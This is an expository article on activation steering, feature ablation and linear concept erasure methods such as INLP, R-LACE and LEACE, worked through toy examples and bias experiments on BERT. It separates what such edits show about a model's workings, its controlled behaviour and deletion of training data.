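# What Steering and Feature Ablation Can Show About Safe Control and Training-Data Deletion

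## What is edited, and the three claims made about the edit

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new one. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the last list determines which word is likely to come next. Researchers can change the numbers partway through this process and see what the model writes.

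People make such edits for three purposes. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, use them to find out what a model relies on. Developers use them to make a model refuse dangerous requests or flatter its users less. Some people also offer them as proof that a model has lost something it learned from its training data. The algebra is nearly the same in all three cases, so it is easy to mistake evidence that an edit achieves one purpose for evidence that it achieves another.

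### Representations, directions and probes

A network contains two kinds of number. Training fixes the weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The model computes the activations afresh for every input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾): the activations at layer l are a function of those at the layer below, and the weights determine the function. The whole list of activations at one layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer, also known as its hidden state. The usual symbol is x for the representation of a single input and X for the representation as it varies across inputs. (Strictly, a language model has one such list for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one.)

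Real representations have thousands of numbers, but those in this toy model have only two. A researcher feeds the model many sentences that contain a postal address and many that don't, then averages the representations at layer 5 for each group. The address sentences average (5, 5) and the others average (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). This arrow of length one, called a direction, points from "no address" towards "address". The dot product v·x, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, measures how far a representation x lies along v. The average for the address sentences scores 7, and the average for the others scores 2.

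A concept, written Z, is a property of inputs that someone can label, such as whether the text contains an address. A probe is a classifier trained to predict Z from X. The simplest probe for the toy model predicts "address" whenever v·x is above 4.5, halfway between the two averages. A new sentence with x = (4, 3) scores 4.8, so the probe predicts that it contains an address. This probe is linear because it compares a weighted sum with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can detect patterns that no single weighted sum would show.

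The idea that a concept lies along a direction goes back to word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggested that a single direction represented gender across different words. The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the hidden state and each c is the vector for one concept present in the input. If this were exactly right, subtracting one vector would remove one concept and leave the others unchanged, which is why these edits are attractive.

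The linear representation hypothesis is not exactly right. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list concepts that take other shapes, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. These counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as not one of the "some". The mathematical derivations covered in the survey also apply only to a model's final layer, while most editing happens in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is definite only if it is about a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, "models represent addresses linearly" is too vague to check, but one can check whether a linear probe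 at layer 5 of a particular model finds addresses in a particular set of sentences.

### Three ways to change a representation

**Steering** adds a chosen vector while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

α sets the strength and sign of the edit. With α = −3, the sentence at (4, 3) moves to (2.2, 0.6), and its address score drops from 4.8 to 1.8. Every input moves by the same amount, whether or not it contains an address.

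**Projection** removes whatever part of the representation lies along v:

x′ = x − (v·x)v

The same sentence moves to (1.12, −0.84), and every input, including this one, now scores exactly zero. Researchers who use this edit to switch off a behaviour usually call it directional ablation.

**SAE feature ablation** needs a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each representation as a combination of a few of them, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z's at zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and zⱼ is how strongly the input activates it. To ablate a feature is to set its zⱼ to zero:

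x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ

Suppose the SAE represents the toy sentence as 3 units of an address feature along v plus 2.2 units of another feature along (1, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 0.6) that it does not capture. Ablating the address feature gives (2.2, 0.6), the same point that steering reached. The score along v is still 1.8 because the other feature and the remainder both point partly along v. Ablating the address feature is therefore different from removing the address direction, even when the two arrows coincide.

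All three edits flip the probe's guess to "no address", but that alone doesn't put the sentence where an ordinary sentence without an address would be. Such sentences average 2 on this scale, so projecting to zero overshoots, and it also shifts the ordinary sentences. Ablation can change a model's answers to harmless text for a similar reason. *Centered Ablation* (2026) analyzes the state after the model's last block and traces these changes to a component that the direction shares with hidden states in general. It proposes removing that component from the direction before ablating.

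The direction may also be wrong. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) split the work into two steps: identifying how a model represents a concept, and then using the result to control the model. Averaging two sets of sentences is one way to do the first step. If all the address sentences in the toy experiment also happened to contain digits, v may be mostly a digit direction, and being careful in the second step will not fix that. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues point out that an SAE finds one sparse way to rewrite the activations, but there may be others, and a feature may not match the name someone gives it.

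### Edits at run time and edits to the weights

Each of the edits above can happen while the model runs. A few lines of code intercept x at layer 5, change it and let the computation continue. The weights never change, so removing the code restores the original model.

A developer can also write a projection into the weights. If W is a matrix whose output the layer adds to the representation, the developer replaces it with

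W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

W′ can add nothing along v, whatever the layer computes. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) presents both forms and lists the matrices that write to a transformer's running representation: the embeddings and the attention and feed-forward output matrices in each layer. The developer has to edit all of these matrices to keep v out of the representation throughout. *SWEET* (2026) applies the same formula only to selected neurons and attention heads, so the rest can still write along v. "We edited the weights" can therefore mean anything from changing a few columns of one matrix to changing every layer.

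The distinction between run-time and weight edits matters most when the model leaves its owner's control. A weight edit is stored in the weight file, so it remains when the file is copied. A run-time edit protects a system only while its operator keeps the code in place, and anyone who obtains the weight file gets the unedited model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore classes run-time interventions as external filters.

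A weight edit does not delete training data, because W′ is W with one direction of its output removed, and every training example that shaped W still shapes W′. *SoK* (2025) divides methods by their intent, with removal acting on the parameters and suppression acting anywhere from the input to the output scores. Suppressed information no longer shows in the outputs, although the representations or the weights still hold it. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, count many methods that change the parameters through retraining or editing as suppression too, because they only make unwanted outputs less likely.

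### The three claims

A developer might project the address direction out of layer 5 and report that the model has stopped writing addresses. The report could support a claim about how the model works, one about how it will behave, or one about its training data.

A **diagnostic claim** holds that the model's behaviour on the tested inputs depends on a certain feature or direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a concept can be read from a representation from whether the rest of the computation uses that representation. A probe tests only the first, while an edit gives evidence about the second. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If changing the activations changes how often a model refuses, a researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new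 ways of tricking the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that an intervention can succeed without reproducing the computation that the unmodified model performs.

A **control claim** holds that the edit keeps behaviour within stated limits on the inputs the model receives in use, without harmful side effects. Those inputs include untested prompts, some written by people trying to defeat the edit. The limits are a matter of policy, which facts about activations cannot settle. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bomb-making should withhold only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard for safety-relevant interventions, which must be robust, specific and "mechanistically understood". The last condition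 goes beyond the control claim, since an edit could keep a model within limits without anyone understanding why. But understanding why an edit works gives some reason to expect it to work on untested inputs.

A **deletion claim** is the claim that the model no longer depends on particular training examples. The edited model is usually compared with one retrained without those examples, and its good or bad behaviour matters only to the extent that it differs from the retrained model's.

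| | Diagnostic claim | Control claim | Deletion claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The prompts in the test | All prompts the system meets in use, hostile ones included | Any prompt that could reveal a dependence on the examples |
| Predictors or users | The probe or output measure the researcher chose | Everyone with access to the system | Anyone, including a person who holds the weights |
| Layers | The layer or layers edited | No particular layer; the final output counts | The whole model |
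| Subject | Activations and their effect on output | Behaviour of the system in use | Weights, and the training examples that shaped them |

A result can also concern representations alone. *LEACE* (2023), a concept-erasure method, transforms representations so that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness. This is representational removal, but only relative to linear predictors. The method doesn't train the model further or examine its parameters, so it needs little compute, and its guarantee covers only the transformed activations, not what the weights retain.

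### A concept and the examples that taught it

Suppose a model was trained on a million postal addresses, including that of a woman who lives at 14 Mill Lane. The model learned from all the addresses together how to recognise an address and write a plausible new one. Given her name, it may also produce her street and house number, an ability that may come from her record alone.

If a person asks a developer to delete her data, the right remedy is to retrain the model without her record. The retrained model will still have the concept "address". Erasing that concept instead would interfere with the model's handling of everyone's addresses and leave in the weights whatever her record put there. How much retraining changes the model depends on the record's influence. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) measures memorisation as the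 chance that a model trained with an example predicts it correctly, minus the chance for a model trained without it. A house number is hard to guess from other people's, so a model that completes hers reliably has probably memorised it, and deletion should remove that ability. If the model never memorised the record and the record had little effect on other predictions, the retrained model will hardly differ from the original, so a correct deletion can leave the model unchanged.

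Even after deletion, the model could still print her address. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model may still generate from what it has learned about phone numbers in general, even after every record of that number has been removed from the training data. Preventing that output requires control. She could have control without deletion if a filter blocked "14 Mill Lane" while the weights still depended on her record, or deletion without control if a model retrained without her record happened to generate the address.

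Unlearning is the common name for any procedure meant to make a trained model behave as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for the deletion of specified training data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, judged against a model that never saw any example of it. For addresses, that would mean finding every address in the training data, and they concede that a complete set is often impossible to specify. So when a developer says a model has "unlearned" something, the target could be one woman's record, the concept of an address, or just the model's habit of printing either. Each claim needs its own evidence, so readers need to know which tests the edited model would have to pass for the claim to be true.

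## Erasing a concept linearly, and what the theorem guarantees

In the toy model of addresses, the address sentences averaged (5, 5) and the others (2, 1). Projecting out the direction v also gave both groups the same average, (0.8, −0.6). A theorem from 2023 shows that training a linear probe is useless if and only if the groups' averages are equal. Earlier methods often removed more than necessary.

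### Removing one direction after another

Early work on gender bias in word vectors removed hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (*Null It Out*, 2020) instead learned the directions from labelled data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and projects out the direction the classifier used. It then trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until a linear classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class. They called the resulting data "linearly guarded".

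"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. A linear classifier could at first tell male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones lowered it only to 80.7%.

One round of INLP is often not enough. Suppose the representation is X = (g + s, g), where the concept s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and g is an unrelated feature with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of s. The best least-squares predictor of s subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers s exactly. INLP therefore projects out the direction (1, −1), and both numbers become g + s/2. These still correlate with s, so a second round removes the direction (1, 1), which leaves (0, 0) and erases g along with the concept.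 This happens because a classifier's weights depend on how the features correlate with one another as well as on where the classes differ.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the predictor is a linear regression. Their own method, R-LACE, fixes the number of directions to remove and then searches for the projection P that does the most harm to the best linear predictor θ. Both work on the same sum over the training examples,

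Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

where ℓ is the prediction loss and yₙ is the concept label. Training θ lowers the sum and training P raises it. For least-squares regression this contest has an exact solution, which is to remove the direction in which the representation covaries with the concept. In the example that direction is (1, 0), so R-LACE drops the first number and leaves (0, g). For classification they found no exact solution. They let P range over blends of projections, which makes the optimisation better behaved, and alternate small steps for θ and P.

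On real data, R-LACE had to remove one direction to hide gender in BERT's representations of short biographies, while INLP had to remove about a hundred. BERT is an early language model still common in this research. A classifier predicting the person's profession was 79.14% accurate before erasure, 78.86% after R-LACE and 71.94% after INLP.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed Mean Projection, a method for two-class concepts that needs no search. It projects out the difference between the two class averages, as in the address example. One such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. There was not yet a proof that it would work against every linear predictor.

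### The theorem

*LEACE* supplied the proof, using a definition of linear guardedness based on losses instead of accuracy. A linear predictor is a function η(x) = b + Mx, where M is a matrix of weights and b is a constant. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. X linearly guards Z if, for every nonnegative convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

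The theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class has the same mean representation: E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for each class i.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor and look at its loss within one class. By Jensen's inequality, which restates the definition of convexity for random variables, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at the class's average representation:

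E[L(b + MX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + M·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + M·E[X], Z)].

The last step uses the assumption that all class means equal E[X]. Since b + M·E[X] doesn't depend on the input, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction. So for every linear predictor, some constant prediction has a loss at least as low.

The converse can be proved with cross-entropy loss alone. Adding a small weight on a component of X to the best constant prediction changes the loss at a rate proportional to the difference between the class means on that component. If the constant prediction is optimal, every such rate is zero, so the class means are equal on every component.

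The link with covariance is one line of algebra. Write Zⱼ for a label that is 1 for class j and 0 otherwise. Then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

If half of the toy sentences contain an address, the first number has an overall mean of 3.5, and its covariance with the address label is 0.5 × (5 − 3.5) = 0.75. After the projection, sentences with and without an address have the same mean, and the covariance is zero.

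The theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose class A has a one-number representation that equals 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, while class B has −3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so the representation is linearly guarded, and logistic regression on unlimited data would learn nothing from it. Yet the rule "guess A if the number is negative" is right 75% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the usual ways of training a linear probe will fail, but it doesn't guarantee what the 2020 definition required, that no threshold on a weighted sum can beat guessing.

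### The smallest edit that works

An edit of the form r(x) = Ax + b makes X linearly guarded exactly when A·Cov(X, Z) = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including the one that turns every representation into zeros. LEACE is the edit that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the representation:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W here is a whitening matrix, the inverse square root of X's covariance matrix, not a matrix of network weights. W⁺ is the matrix that undoes the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto W·Cov(X, Z), the directions in which the whitened data covary with the concept.

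Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean from x and whitens the result, so that across the data the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It then picks out the part that covaries with the concept, reverses the whitening on that part, and subtracts it from the original x.

In the example X = (g + s, g), a change in g moves the point along (1, 1) and a change in s moves it along (1, 0). These arrows are 45 degrees apart, so a projection that removes one at right angles also cuts into the other. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the whitening matrix works out as 1/√5 times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3). Applying it to X gives

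WX = g·(1, 2)/√5 + s·(2, −1)/√5.

After whitening, the arrows for g and s are at right angles, so P can pick out the s part without including any of g. Reversing the whitening turns that part into (s, 0). Subtracting it from (g + s, g) leaves (g, g).

The mean squared change under LEACE is E[s²] = 1. R-LACE and Mean Projection drop the first coordinate here, which changes it by g + s and gives a mean squared change of E[(g + s)²] = 2. INLP removes both coordinates, which gives 3. Earlier researchers had favoured orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest place in a given subspace. But guardedness determines only which directions must be removed, not where the points should land, and LEACE uses this freedom to replace the first coordinate with a copy of the second. This replacement is the same for every input and doesn't depend on s, so labels are needed to fit the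 edit but not to apply it.

In this example g and s are independent, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can recover s from (g, g). In general, LEACE removes only the covariance between the representation and the concept.

The change is also smallest on average, not for every input. For example, the point (0, 1) moves to (1, 1), which is further from the origin. In concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer of a network, this stretching made the representations in some models grow until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. The remedy was to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection. Both satisfy A·Cov(X, Z) = 0, so any blend does too.

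### Keeping what the task needs

Even a small change to the representation can substantially reduce task accuracy if the concept correlates with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues found this in 2020 when they used INLP to erase dialect information from a classifier that judged whether tweets were happy or sad. When both dialects were equally common in each class, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.75, but when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

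Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this with a method called SPLINCE, also spelled SPLICE. It keeps the LEACE condition and adds another one:

A·Cov(X, Z) = 0 and A·Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y),

where Y is the task label. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representation least. This is possible only if the concept and the task do not covary with the same direction, since nobody can remove a direction and keep it.

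Suppose the task in the running example is to predict y = g + s. The original representation has covariance (2, 1) with y, while LEACE's output (g, g) has covariance (1, 1). SPLINCE compensates for the lost s by doubling g in the first coordinate. Its output (2g, g) restores the covariance to (2, 1), at a mean squared change of 2. This output contains no more information about y than (g, g) does, because both consist of g alone.

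Holstege and colleagues proved a limit on their own method, SPLINCE. If two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted on either output makes the same predictions, provided the refit has no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the loss has a unique minimum. This is because the classifier can learn weights that compensate for the difference between the outputs. SPLINCE can therefore differ from LEACE only when the refit includes a penalty or when the later layers are left unchanged, as they usually are in a large language model.

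In experiments consistent with this, they trained classifiers to recognise professors while varying how strongly that label correlated with being male, then tested them on biographies without the correlation. When the two labels matched 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance between representation and task. SPLINCE keeps all of it by construction, and gave better accuracy than LEACE as the correlation grew stronger. The advantage disappeared when they refit the classifiers with a very weak penalty.

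In language models, preserving covariance did not always preserve behaviour. Holstege and colleagues measured how a profession's stereotype score and factual gender score ("waiter" against "waitress") affect the odds that a model continues a sentence with "he" rather than "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied those odds by 3.59, and a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied them by 15.71, where a multiplier of 1 would mean no effect. After LEACE the multipliers were 0.85 and 12.14, and after SPLINCE they were 0.79 and 24.27. Both methods almost eliminated the stereotype's effect, but SPLINCE made the factual effect stronger than in the unedited model. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.02 to 13.43 under SPLINCE and to 7.68 under LEACE. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when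 preserving the covariance helps.

Another way to protect the task is to separate the concepts before erasing one. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the overlap between two concepts by how much harder one is to predict after LEACE erases the other. They then train a transformation that reduces this overlap and run an existing eraser on the result. Accuracy on the combination of task label and concept where the classifier does worst rose by 21.89 points on average, at comparable levels of concept leakage.

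### The biographies experiment

The standard test for these methods uses nearly 400,000 biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turns each biography into a representation, and a linear classifier predicts the profession from it. The measure of bias is the true-positive-rate gap. For nurses, this is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses whom the classifier correctly identifies. The overall figure is the root mean square of the gaps across professions.

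The *LEACE* experiment kept BERT's weights fixed and edited the output of its last layer. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close but was about a hundred times slower. With LEACE, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Before the edit, the model also tended to do better on women in professions where women are common. The correlation measuring this pattern fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

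The experimenters then refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, and the gap went back up to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the earlier reduction in the gap, even though logistic regression could not predict gender from these same representations.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal averages for women and men overall, but not within each profession. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. A linear "nurse" score averages 10 for female nurses, 0 for female surgeons, 16 for male nurses and 6 for male surgeons. Both genders average 8 overall, as guardedness requires, yet men score 6 points higher in each profession. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable if the score still tells nurses from surgeons. If it ignored gender within each profession,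 women would average higher than men because more of them are nurses.

The result on refitted classifiers helps to interpret the rebound. Without a penalty, the refitted predictions depend only on which directions the eraser removed, so a gentler eraser that removes the same direction could not have prevented it. Other experiments that refit the profession classifier after erasure also found modest gains from removing a single direction:

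| Experiment | Directions removed | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LEACE*, fixed BERT | 1 | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, R-LACE, fixed BERT | 1 | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, R-LACE, BERT trained further on professions | 1 | 85.1% → 85.1% | 0.123 → 0.117 |
| Holstege and colleagues, LEACE, BERT trained further on professions | 1 | 81.6% → 81.6% | 0.142 → 0.131 |
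| Ravfogel and colleagues, INLP, fixed BERT | up to 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

The models and measurements differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Removing one direction cut the gap by between 5% and 25%. INLP cut it by about half, but it removed far more than one direction and lowered accuracy by almost six points. In that experiment, each round also trained its gender classifier on people from a single profession, because gender can remain predictable within a profession such as nursing even when the dataset as a whole is guarded.

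The biographies experiment is therefore good evidence of representational removal, because linear probes for gender fail at that layer on that kind of data. It is much weaker evidence for a control claim about fair decisions, because the size of the gap depends on a classifier that someone can refit later. The 2022 R-LACE paper had already called the connection between predicting gender and the gap "not clear cut".

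### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers linear predictors applied to the edited representation. Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the concept, and the later layers of a neural network are nonlinear. An edit just before a final linear layer is therefore much more reliable than one in the middle of the network. Ravfogel and colleagues advise users in both of their papers to pass the erased vectors only to linear classifiers.

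The guarantee also covers only the concept as labelled. If the labels record whether a biography is about a man or a woman, LEACE equalises the means of those two groups. It does not equalise the means of different ethnic groups, or of men and women within one profession, unless the labels include these as well. It also alters whatever else covaries with the labels, so erasing gender can make predictions of profession less accurate.

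The means are guaranteed to be equal only for the distribution of inputs used to fit the eraser, so a developer who uses it on a different collection of text has no guarantee that they will still match. In the example of nurses and surgeons, suppose the edited model is used at a hospital where half of the women and half of the men are nurses. The women's average score is now 5 and the men's is 11, so a linear probe can predict gender again, even though neither the model nor the edit has changed.

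Finally, the theorem applies to the true means, but a developer can only estimate them from a finite sample. The error in any one estimated mean shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but a BERT representation has 768 numbers, and small errors in all of them add up. As a rough guide, suppose each class follows a bell curve with the same spread, and a linear probe could predict the concept with 99% accuracy before the erasure. If the developer estimates the direction from 1,000 examples per class, the best linear predictor would still reach a little over 70% on new inputs after the erasure. With 100,000 examples per class, it would reach between 52% and 53%.

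Testing on the examples used to fit the eraser will not reveal this problem. On those examples the estimated means are the true ones, so the covariance is exactly zero and a linear probe trained on them detects nothing, however small the sample. The probe needs fresh training and test examples, drawn from the inputs the system will receive in use.

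## Testing for what remains after linear erasure

Let a and s be two independent coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1. The concept is s, and the representation is

X = (a, a·s).

When s is +1, X is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability. When s is −1, X is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so X already linearly guards s and LEACE returns it unchanged. Logistic regression trained on unlimited data would give every point a probability of one half. But the product of X's two coordinates is always s.

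A linear probe cannot multiply, but the later layers of a neural network can do the equivalent. Many networks contain units that compute max(0, u) for some weighted sum u, and two such units recover the concept exactly:

s = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1.

The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 or −2 when s is +1, and 0 when s is −1, so the right-hand side is 1 or −1, respectively. A single layer of a large language model has thousands of nonlinear units. A failed linear probe at layer 5 is therefore weak evidence that layer 6 cannot use the concept.

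*LEACE* gives a reason to worry less about this. If the linear representation hypothesis is roughly right, erasing a concept from a deep network may not require nonlinear methods. Concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer, relies on this. If layer 6 computes s and writes it along a direction, the eraser at layer 6 removes it. But a layer could also write s multiplied by some other sign, as in the example, and the erasers would not remove that. It is unclear how often trained networks do this. Scrubbing also does not address the step after the last eraser, where the model turns its final representation into an output.

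### What a classifier's labels can reveal

Suppose a developer erases gender from a model's last layer and trains a new classifier on the result to predict professions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether the predicted professions can still reveal gender. Earlier papers had assumed that they can't, because only a linear layer follows the erasure.

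The classifiers in question are log-linear models, which turn weighted sums into probabilities. To measure leakage, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used V-information, where V is a family of predictors:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

The V-information from X to Z is the lowest cross-entropy loss that a predictor in V can reach when predicting Z without seeing X, minus the lowest it can reach with X. If V contains every possible predictor, this difference is the ordinary mutual information I(X; Z), the number of bits that X carries about Z. This version of guardedness requires the V-information to be below some small ε when V is the set of log-linear models.

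If the concept and the task both have two values, they proved that the predicted labels also have V-information below ε. A two-class classifier has one straight boundary, and its label shows only which side of it an input is on. Any guess about the concept from that label is therefore a linear rule with the same boundary, so it can't be useful if no linear rule on the representation is.

The proof assumes that the predictors in V output only two probabilities, δ on one side of the boundary and 1 − δ on the other. Ordinary logistic regression doesn't meet this assumption because its probabilities change gradually with distance from the boundary. LEACE's guarantee doesn't ensure that the assumption holds. In the sign example, a line can separate (1, −1) from the other three points. If a classifier answers "yes" at that point and "no" at the others, s is always −1 when the answer is "yes" and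 is +1 two-thirds of the time when the answer is "no". The classifier's answers therefore carry about 0.31 bits of information about s, even though X linearly guards s.

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version based on accuracy, which is easier to check. Suppose the two concept values are equally common and no linear classifier beats guessing by as much as ε. Then, when a linear classifier is used for any two-class task, the differences in how often inputs with each concept value receive each label add up to at most 4ε over both labels. In the sign example, the best linear classifier is right 75% of the time, 25 percentage points better than guessing, so the total can be as large as 1. The classifier above reaches this total because it answers "yes" for half of the inputs with s = −1 and for none with s = +1. A developer who wants to rely on the two-class result therefore needs to know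 the accuracy of the best linear classifier, which a probe's loss does not show.

With four classes, the labels can reveal the concept completely. Give the classes these weight vectors, with α > 0:

θ₁ = α(1, 1), θ₂ = α(−1, 1), θ₃ = α(−1, −1), θ₄ = α(1, −1).

For the point (1, 1), the dot products are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. Softmax, the function that turns a multiclass model's scores into probabilities, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. At α = 3, class 1 gets a probability of 99.5%. The other three points work the same way, so the predicted class is the point's quadrant. Since s is +1 in classes 1 and 3 and −1 in classes 2 and 4, a second linear model that takes the class label as its input can predict s perfectly.

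The four scores are linear functions of X, so they are as well guarded as X. Picking the largest score is the nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any data that linear boundaries divide into regions, each with a single concept value.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the mutual information they carry about something else. X carried one bit of mutual information about s from the start, even though its V-information for log-linear models was zero. Processing can increase V-information because it can perform computations that the predictors in V cannot. *LEACE* uses the data-processing inequality to argue that a model cannot use a concept that no predictor in V can detect, provided that V is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors do not meet that condition for a model that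 ends in a softmax.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of the biographies, after R-LACE had reduced the accuracy of linear gender classifiers to within 2 percentage points of always guessing the larger group. They first trained two-class profession classifiers on 15 pairs of professions, and the predicted labels revealed little about gender. They then trained classifiers whose labels had no fixed meaning and served only to help a second model predict gender. The labels carried some information about gender when there were two of them, and the second model could predict gender almost perfectly when there were four to eight.

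These labels came from training against the eraser, so an ordinary profession classifier may leak less. Still, the experiment shows that a softmax layer could use information that remained after erasure. A language model's output layer is also a softmax, over tens of thousands of tokens, so even an edit just before that layer does not guarantee that the output is independent of the concept.

### Kernel erasure

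An obvious response to the sign example is to give the eraser the product x₁x₂ as an extra feature. Kernel methods generalise this. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and corresponds to a list of features φ(x), which may be infinitely long. A kernel eraser applies linear erasure to φ(x). If φ(x) contains all products of two coordinates, the eraser finds and removes x₁x₂.

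The guarantee then covers only linear predictors on φ(x). For example, take three independent random signs a, b and s, and let X = (a, b, a·b·s). Every coordinate and every product of two coordinates has the same average whether s is +1 or −1, so an eraser limited to these features changes nothing. A predictor can still recover s by multiplying all three coordinates. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make the same objection to two published kernel methods. They argue that a predictor can exploit nonlinear patterns in the kernel's feature space, and that linear erasure there would ensure independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

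### Obliviator and the cost of independence

Their own method, Obliviator, tries to make the erased representation statistically independent of the concept. If it succeeds, no predictor of any kind can do better than guessing. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which looks for smooth functions f and g such that f(X) covaries with g(Z) and adds up the squared strengths of all such relationships. From n examples, the estimate is

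HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH).

K holds the similarities between all pairs of representations, L holds the similarities between their concept labels, and H subtracts averages. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true HSIC is zero only if the representations X and the labels Z are independent.

In the sign example, the four points are the corners of a square. Suppose the width of the Gaussian kernel gives neighbouring corners a similarity of 0.5. Opposite corners then have a similarity of 0.25, and each point has a similarity of 1 with itself. Two points drawn from the same class are equally likely to be identical or opposite, so their average similarity is 0.625. Two points from different classes are always neighbours, so their average similarity is 0.5. For a two-valued concept, HSIC is proportional to the difference between these averages, so here it is above zero. If similarity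 were the plain dot product, both averages would be zero, and HSIC would be zero despite the dependence.

Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small neural network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and the concept while keeping the output's HSIC with the original representation high. Then it selects functions of that output that covary with the information worth keeping but have zero covariance with the concept. The result is the input to the next round. The supervised version also uses the task labels, with the aim of preserving the information that predicts them.

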